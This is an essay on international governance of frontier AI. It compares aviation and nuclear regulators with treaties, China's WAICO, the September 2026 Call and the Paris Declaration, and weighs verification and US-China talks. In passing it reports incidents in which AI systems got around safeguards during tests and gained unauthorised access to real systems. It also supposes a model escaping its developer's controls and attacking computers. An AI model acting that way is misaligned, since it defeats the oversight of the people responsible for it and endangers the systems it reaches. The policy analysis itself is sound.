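Even exclusion from large markets may not make a large country comply. After invading Ukraine in 2022, Russia put hundreds of leased foreign aircraft on its own register so that its airlines could keep flying them, although the Convention does not allow valid registration in two countries at once. ICAO issued a safety warning, and the EU added Russian airlines to its list. Russia kept flying many of the aircraft within its borders, where no foreign authority could ground them.

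Two further features of ICAO would cause problems for an AI regulator that copied them. Taiwan is not a member, because China opposes its participation in UN agencies. Its airlines can follow the standards anyway, but an AI regulator that relied on control of chips would need to include Taiwan, the home of the chipmaker TSMC. The Convention also frees states from their obligations in wartime, or if they declare a national emergency and notify the Council. A government that believed it was losing a race to build advanced AI might be tempted to declare an emergency to escape those obligations.

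### What AI companies need from other countries

Common aviation rules survived the worldwide spread of aircraft because aircraft on international flights have to land where foreign officials can see them. Each aircraft displays its registration, carries its certificates and needs an airport. Airlines also want safety because a crash destroys an expensive aircraft and frightens customers. Governments want it too, and gain nothing when another country's airliners crash.

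AI companies that sell access to models on their own servers are in a fairly similar position to airlines. They need continued access to foreign customers, and governments can fine them or order them to stop serving a country. A large market such as the EU could treat them as the United States treated Mexican airlines, allowing existing services to continue but refusing new models until the companies' home government met an agreed standard. This would work best against a company that earned much of its income abroad.

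Developers who rent chips depend on foreigners even more when the cloud company is based abroad, as it often is, because the company can end the service as soon as its government tells it to. Developers who buy chips also depend on foreign suppliers. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* notes that each type of equipment on the nuclear suppliers' control list has between 6 and 59 manufacturers, whereas many steps in the AI chip supply chain have only one to three. But a buyer needs the supplier only until the chips arrive, while an airline needs permission to land for as long as it flies abroad. Withholding chips is therefore a slower penalty than denying landing permission, unless the chips have built-in licences that expire.

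Manufacturers that export cars or medical devices containing AI also need foreign markets. Importing countries already require safety approval for such products and could add a condition about the AI. But customs officers could not see which AI model a car contained, so they would have to rely on the manufacturer's records or on tests.

Once someone has downloaded an open-weight model to run on a private computer, they need nothing more from abroad. A developer that gives its weights away has less to lose from a trade ban than one that sells access, although many companies do both. Governments could order the websites that host open models to remove one, but people who already had copies could still share them. Military programmes that had enough chips and did not sell their models would also be largely out of reach.

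AI companies also have a weaker interest in safety than airlines do. A developer would suffer if its model gave customers dangerous medical advice, but if the model helped criminals break into hospitals' computers, much of the harm would fall on people who are not its customers. A government might even want its companies to build a model with that ability. Common rules are therefore easier to imagine for reliability and testing than for capabilities that give one country an advantage over another.

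Small drones are hard to police because they are cheap and don't need an airport. The Chicago Convention requires special permission for a pilotless aircraft to enter another country, but most hobby drones never cross a border. In December 2018, reported drone sightings at London's Gatwick Airport disrupted about 1,000 flights, affecting some 140,000 passengers, and the police never identified a culprit. Governments now register many drone owners and forbid flights near airports, but they accept that some people will ignore the rules. They can tolerate this because one small drone can usually do only limited damage, which may not be true of every open-weight model.

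## What governments have accepted and refused

The nuclear and aviation agencies exist because governments wanted them enough to sign treaties and pay for inspectors. The great powers' treatment of earlier weapons and the AI agreements they have signed or refused since 2023 give some idea of what they would accept for AI.

### Weapons that great powers have given up

In *International governance of advancing artificial intelligence*, Emery-Xu, Jordan and Trager (2024) searched the history of arms control and found no clear case of major powers agreeing to restrict the development of a powerful military technology that had no ready substitute. They listed 42 agreements made since 1868 and looked closely at three that might seem to qualify. For each, they considered whether the weapon was useful, whether the signatories had a substitute, and whether the treaty restricted development or only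 deployment.

The closest precedent is the 1972 convention on biological weapons, which bans states from developing, producing or stockpiling them. The major powers signed it, but they had reasons to give these weapons up. A germ can infect the army that releases it, and the major powers already had nuclear weapons. British analysts thought biological weapons would add only a "negligible" deterrent to nuclear ones. The signatories also doubted that anyone could check compliance, so they included no inspections, and the Soviet Union flagrantly violated the convention.

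The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 forbids states to place nuclear weapons in orbit but not to develop them, and the superpowers had largely lost interest in putting them there by then. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972 limited defences that would not have worked well anyway, and the United States withdrew from it when missile defence began to look practical.

The finding is less solid than it first appears, because historians judge afterwards whether a weapon was "powerful" or had a "substitute". They can explain almost any successful treaty by saying that nobody badly wanted the weapon. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which Emery-Xu and colleagues list but do not discuss, is harder to explain this way. The United States, Britain, Japan, France and Italy limited their battleships, then the main measure of naval power, and scrapped dozens of ships. Cruisers, submarines and aircraft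 carriers could be called substitutes, and the navies later built many of them. Japan abandoned the limits in the 1930s.

The list also understates how much inspection great powers have tolerated. It classes the START I and New START treaties as relying on "national technical means", mainly satellites and other remote sensing. But both treaties also let American and Russian inspectors visit each other's missile bases, up to 18 times a year under New START. This is a useful precedent for counting chips in a rival's data centres, but a weaker one for limiting frontier AI, because when the treaties were signed each side had so many warheads that a few more made little difference.

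### A club, verified limits or a monopoly

Emery-Xu and colleagues weigh three ways governments could deliberately control advanced AI. They also discuss a fourth possibility, in which one country gets so far ahead that it can dictate terms.

The first option, called "NPT+", is a club modelled on the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Leading states would keep the technology, agree on norms for using it, deny it to everyone else and share some of its benefits as compensation. Such a club needs relatively little inspection, because tracking goods that cross borders is less intrusive than checking what happens inside a rival's buildings. Cheating also matters less, since the tenth country to acquire nuclear weapons changes the balance of power much less than the first did.

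A club would be enough only if the danger levelled off. The United States and the Soviet Union could agree to reduce their warheads because each could already retaliate after any attack. If every improvement in AI kept bringing a military advantage, the club's members would keep racing each other.

Members of a non-proliferation club have to want to keep others out, as the United States and the Soviet Union did in 1968. The United States and China, however, are competing to supply other countries with AI. The American government promotes exports of complete packages of chips, models and software to its allies, while Chinese companies publish their models' weights. Both governments would have to reverse part of their trade policy before they could run such a club together.

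The second option is verified limits on what everyone may develop, including the leading states. These would address more of the danger, but a government would accept them only if it expected to catch a cheating rival in time. Roughly, the agreement has to satisfy

time to discover a violation + time to stop it < time to gain a decisive advantage.

Suppose a government hides 10,000 chips that each sustain 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second. A training run of 10²⁶ operations would take

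10²⁶ / (10⁴ × 4 × 10¹⁴) = 2.5 × 10⁷ seconds,

or about 290 days. If inspectors found the site after 180 days and other governments needed another 90 to shut it down, they would have about 20 days to spare. If better algorithms cut the necessary compute by two-thirds, the run would finish in a little over three months, well before the inspectors found it.

Governments would also consider what would happen if the agreement collapsed. A country that had closed data centres would not want its rival to be able to reopen more of them. Many treaties survive because each side expects the other to retaliate against cheating, but Emery-Xu and colleagues warn that a single violation involving very advanced AI might leave the victim unable to retaliate.

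### International monopoly

The remaining option is an *international monopoly*, a single body that would control the most advanced AI development on behalf of all countries. It revives the approach of the American Acheson–Lilienthal Report of March 1946, on which Baruch based his plan. The report unanimously concluded that inspection alone could never make countries secure. If states could run nuclear plants for some purposes and not others, they would argue endlessly about which plants were allowed. If only an international authority could run them, any national plant would be a violation, whatever its purpose.

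The same reasoning applies to data centres. Inspectors supervising national AI projects have to find out what thousands of chips are computing. If an international body had a monopoly, they would mainly have to make sure nobody else had enough chips for a frontier training run. States and companies could still write code and analyse data, but could not train the most advanced models without that body.

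States would worry about who controlled that body. One possible safeguard is to require several cryptographic keys to start a training run, with each major power holding one. Another is to build the facility where any major power could destroy it with conventional weapons. Emery-Xu and colleagues acknowledge that a group of states might still capture the body, that the body might seize power itself, and that poorer countries would hesitate to trust it. If even a modest model could help someone make a biological weapon, the world would also need verification outside the monopoly.

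Transferring ownership would be at least as difficult. In 1946 the American government controlled its bomb project and could offer to hand it over. Today five American companies own most of the world's AI compute, and an international monopoly would have to buy, seize or lease a large part of it with the American government's consent.

Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest that a monopoly might instead emerge on its own, because large developers have economies of scale and could use their AI to improve faster than their rivals. There is little sign of this so far among the models on sale, since the best downloadable models are only months behind. Emery-Xu and colleagues judge that it is too soon to know which of the three options is most feasible, although they rate the club as the most feasible multilateral one.

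### Talks without duties at the UN

Current diplomacy is much more modest than any of these options. In July 2026 the UN brought all 193 member states together in Geneva for the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, according to Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026). The UN's scientific panel had its first report ready for discussion, but neither the Dialogue nor the panel can bind anyone.

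The United States opposed even this panel. In February the General Assembly appointed its 40 members by 117 votes to 2, with only the United States and Paraguay against. The panel can still publish evidence without American approval, but an inspectorate would need American permission to enter most of the largest data centres.

The Security Council is the only part of the UN that could bind every country quickly. In 2004 it adopted Resolution 1540, which requires all states to pass laws that keep nuclear, chemical and biological weapons from terrorists and other private groups. The Council could in principle adopt a similar resolution requiring states to license large AI training runs, without waiting for nearly 200 ratifications. The resolution would need votes from nine of the Council's 15 members and no veto.

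The Council met to discuss AI on 23 September 2026. No global framework had followed by November, when António Guterres was still asking for one.

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, opened a legally binding convention on AI for signature in September 2024. The Biden administration, Britain and the EU signed it. But the convention concerns human rights, democracy and the rule of law, exempts national defence, and provides for no inspectors. It shows that states can write a treaty on AI if they leave out what a regulator of frontier development would need.

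### China's new organisation

China has gone furthest in creating a new intergovernmental organisation. Premier Li Qiang proposed the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO) in July 2025, and President Xi Jinping later presented it at a leaders' summit, according to Fudan University. The founding members signed the agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026, with UN Secretary-General António Guterres in attendance. The Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026) reports 29 signatories, including Russia, Indonesia, Pakistan, Kazakhstan and Laos.

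The original signatories included ten African and twelve Asian countries, as well as Brazil, Cuba, Venezuela, Belarus and Serbia, according to AsiaOne's *29 countries sign agreement to establish global AI co-operation body* (2026). Neither the United States nor any EU member was among them. Eight more countries joined at the end of July, according to the ministry's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Has a Group Meeting with Foreign Representatives* (2026): Brunei, Togo, Iran, Sudan, Vietnam, Georgia, Tanzania and Dominica.

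The organisation had 38 founding members by 9 November. Xinhua reported the same day that China had become the first to ratify the agreement. A foreign ministry spokesman said the organisation would focus on practical cooperation and on building AI capacity in the Global South.

RCC's *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026), from a communications body of former Soviet states, lists among WAICO's objectives widening access to AI technology and services and promoting safe and ethical AI. These aims are closer to a development agency's than a regulator's. None of the stated aims would let a foreign inspector into a Chinese data centre or limit the models a member may build. WAICO could acquire such powers later, as the IAEA did, but its members joined for access to AI and might not welcome the change.

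### The September Call

On 21 September 2026, leaders and ministers from 20 countries, together with the president of the European Commission, published a joint appeal, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026). It was partly a response to incidents in which AI systems had got around safeguards during tests and gained unauthorised access to real systems. The signatories wanted companies to accept mandatory testing before release, and governments to coordinate standards and share reports of serious incidents.

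The third request is for UN members to "explore creating an international institution" that could set standards, enable verification and bring states together when AI reaches certain capability thresholds. This goes beyond anything the same governments had asked for in the Geneva process, and is the closest a sizeable group of governments has come to endorsing a global regulator.

A single global regulator is still some way off. The word "explore" commits nobody to creating the institution, and the leaders did not propose giving it the power to punish anyone. If states met because a model had crossed a threshold, they might agree to restrict it, or they might only exchange statements. Even so, the text describes verification as a job for a new institution, which is more than the UN's advisers recommended in 2024.

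Germany, Canada, Australia, Singapore, Spain, South Africa, Kenya and the United Arab Emirates were among the signatories. The United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India were not, although other leaders could still sign. Kazakhstan signed both this and, two months earlier, the agreement on China's organisation, so at least one government did not see the two initiatives as rivals. Joining both was easy because neither required it to accept inspections.

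### The Paris Declaration

On 9 November, nine governments and nine companies signed a declaration in Paris. The governments were Bahrain, Britain, Canada, Finland, France, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway and Sierra Leone, and the companies included OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral AI and Hugging Face. The Dutch Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) contains more specific promises than the September Call, mostly for developers.

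The developers promise to disclose their models' capabilities, limitations and known risks, and to build mechanisms for shutting down models under their control, including during training and internal use. A rule that applied only at release would miss a model that its developer kept for itself. All the signatories agree to publish the non-sensitive results of their evaluations in a standard format, and governments promise confidential channels for whistleblowers.

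Other passages are looser. Developers will support independent evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk". The signatories will explore whether a mechanism for cooperating on incidents would help. They recognise the danger of people removing safeguards from open-weight models but want to preserve the benefits of publishing weights. They do not specify when a developer should hold a model back.

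The signatories state that no single country, company or international organisation can manage all the risks. They leave national authorities to set and supervise safety standards, and do not propose a new institution of the kind suggested in September. For OpenAI and Anthropic, the main national authority is the American government, which did not sign. If either company broke its promise, British or French officials could act under their own laws where it did business, but the declaration gives them no new power.

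The companies' participation still matters. Emery-Xu and colleagues argue that firms are easier to bind than states, because even a country that is behind in AI can fine a multinational company. Two of the leading American developers have now accepted, at least in principle, evaluation and shutdown duties that their own government has not endorsed internationally. Google, Meta and the leading Chinese developers have not joined them.

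### The American case against global governance

The American objection is partly economic. At a summit in Paris in February 2025, Vice President JD Vance warned that excessive regulation could kill a new industry just as it was taking off, and the United States refused to sign the summit's statement. Donald Trump similarly warned that regulation could hamper innovation at talks with Xi in Shenzhen in November 2026, according to Euronews' *US President Trump rejects global AI regulation* (2026).

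Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology adviser, told the Security Council in September 2025 that the United States rejected any attempt by international bodies to assert centralised control over AI. He thought sovereign nations should work together as they chose, without a bureaucracy above them. In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the administration had complained that international organisations promoted burdensome rules and vague codes of conduct, and had accused Chinese companies of trying to shape international standards for facial recognition and surveillance.

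This argument is persuasive against a body in which every country has one vote, because such a body could regulate American companies without bearing the consequences of its mistakes. It is weaker against a narrow body that would set testing standards for a few frontier developers, especially if the United States had a large say in running it. The United States also regulates other countries' AI when it suits American interests. It uses export controls to limit who may buy advanced chips, and other governments have no vote on them.

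### China's case for the UN and open models

China argues that AI affects everyone and so should not belong to a few countries. A foreign ministry spokeswoman said AI is "not the exclusive domain of major countries", according to Xinhua's *AI not monopoly of major countries or arena of confrontation* (2026). At the launch of WAICO, Xi called for a "symphony of global collaboration" instead of a solo performance by one country, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *29 Countries Agree to Establish World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026).

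China has been calling for a larger UN role in AI governance for several years. Its Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023 supported discussions within the UN about an international institution to govern AI, and opposed exclusive groups and the use of technological monopolies to cut off other countries' supplies. The Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs lists openness and keeping AI secure and controllable among China's principles, and in Shenzhen Xi called for AI to remain under human control. China presents open models as part of this programme, because a country that cannot afford to train its own model can download one and adapt it.

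China's position also serves its own interests. A rule against technological monopolies would undermine American chip controls, and countries that build their services on Chinese models may later buy Chinese chips and cloud computing. Koonin's point about self-interest applies to Beijing as much as to Washington. Other countries can still have good reasons to accept China's offer, since a free model gives a ministry in Laos or Tanzania more immediate help than a seat at a conference on frontier safety.

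Openness and control conflict in one respect, since nobody can keep a published model under reliable human control. Beijing could resolve this by letting developers publish most models and holding back the few that fail tests for dangerous abilities, but it has not offered to let an international body decide which ones to hold back.

### What the signatures cover

The table compares the agreements with where AI is developed. The last column uses Stanford HAI's count of notable models released in 2025, which is only a rough guide to who works at the frontier.

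| Agreement | Who has joined | What members must do | Notable absences | Notable models from members' countries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UN Global Dialogue, July 2026 | All 193 UN members | Nothing beyond taking part if they wish | None | All |
| WAICO agreement, July 2026 | 38 founding members | Cooperate through the organisation; no stated limits on development | United States, EU | At least 30, nearly all Chinese |
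| Call for Control, September 2026 | 20 countries and the European Commission | Nothing binding; signatories ask others to act and to explore an institution | United States, China, Britain, France, Japan, India | 1 |
| US–China incident channel, September 2026 | United States and China | Set up a channel and keep talking | Everyone else | 80 |
| Paris Declaration, November 2026 | 9 governments and 9 companies | Political promises on testing, disclosure, shutdown and reporting | United States, China, Germany, India; Google and Meta | 3, not counting American companies that signed |

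Twenty-four countries signed the Call or the Paris Declaration, and five of them signed both. The 24 countries produced three of the notable models. They have far more influence as customers than as developers, and any institution they created alone would have jurisdiction over few frontier companies.

### What Washington and Beijing could settle alone

Because the United States and China hold most of the compute behind the leading systems, an agreement between them could cover most frontier training without a global regulator. Talks between them have started slowly. Their delegations were mismatched at their first official meeting on AI, held in Geneva in May 2024. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* reports that the Americans sent technical experts, while the Chinese delegation included political and foreign policy officials.

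The United States and China did not hold another official AI dialogue for more than two years. In *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, Xiao (2026), a scholar at Tsinghua University in Beijing, calls the gap remarkable given how fast the technology was developing, and argues that practical safety work can continue alongside competition. In May 2026 Trump and Xi agreed to start a new dialogue. Chen (2026), in *Exclusive-US, China gear up for mid-September AI safety dialogue*, reported that the American Treasury secretary would lead the talks.

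At a summit in Washington that ended on 26 September, the United States and China agreed to set up a channel for handling AI incidents and to speed up work on military crisis communications. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported no major breakthroughs. The leaders also agreed to call the technology "super intelligence" (Stan, 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*). The White House expected the two countries' "super intelligence" dialogue to meet by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*).

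An incident channel could be useful if, for example, an American model escaped its developer's controls and began attacking Chinese computers. Washington could tell Beijing that this was an accident before Chinese officials mistook it for a military operation. But the developer would have to tell Washington promptly, and someone in Beijing would have to answer. After the United States shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart.

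Crisis communications have been followed by stronger agreements before. The United States and the Soviet Union set up their hotline in June 1963, signed a partial ban on nuclear tests that August, and agreed on the Non-Proliferation Treaty five years later. Coming close to nuclear war over Cuba in 1962 probably did more to change their minds than the hotline.

A stronger American–Chinese agreement would have to deal with chips and open models, both of which Brookings lists among the issues to settle. The United States might allow China more advanced chips in exchange for Chinese companies no longer publishing models that fail agreed tests for hacking or biological weapons. This would be risky because chips already delivered would stay in China and any model published in violation of the deal would stay public. The two countries could reduce the risk by proceeding in stages, with each chip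 shipment depending on compliance over the previous months.

Neither government seems close to accepting this. The United States would be strengthening its main rival, and China would be giving up part of what makes its models attractive to other countries. Emery-Xu and colleagues argue that states accept limits more readily when they are unsure whether they will be ahead. President Truman insisted that the Soviet Union would never build an atomic bomb, which gave him less reason to compromise in 1946.

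Diffusion could therefore make an agreement both more likely and less effective. As Chinese models get closer to American ones, Washington can be less confident of keeping its lead and might gain more from mutual limits. But by then more developers outside the two countries would also be close behind, and a bilateral agreement would not bind them.

### How a smaller group could grow

A group of willing countries could start without either leader. The Financial Action Task Force began with the G7 and now has 40 members, and many other countries cooperate with it. Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest studying how similar clubs could grow into wider AI agreements. The countries that signed in September and November already agree on much of what such a club would need first, including common tests and a shared way to report incidents.

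Governments could also use market access to put pressure on others, as aviation regulators do. Germany, Japan, Britain and Canada could require the same independent test before a frontier model went on sale, which would spare companies a separate test in each country. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft have already promised to support independent evaluation, and would have less reason to object if Google faced the same requirement.

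Hardware gives the group more leverage in theory than in practice. The Netherlands, through ASML, and Japan both supply essential chipmaking equipment, but they depend on the United States for their defence. They might help the United States withhold equipment from a country that broke common rules, but they would be unlikely to withhold it from American suppliers to make the United States join.

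For poorer countries, the decision depends on what they would get in return. The September Call offers access to scientific expertise and trusted evaluation, while WAICO offers wider access to AI itself. Adding computing power would make the first offer more competitive. A club could give members low-cost time on its data centres if they licensed large training runs and admitted auditors, and withdraw it if they stopped. The United States, which owns most of the computing power, has so far used access to it for other purposes. It relaxed its chip restrictions on the United Arab Emirates after that country's support in the conflict with Iran, according to a headline in MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East.

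The club could test China's open models and restrict their use in member countries without Beijing's consent, but it would need an agreement with Beijing to prevent the release of a dangerous model.
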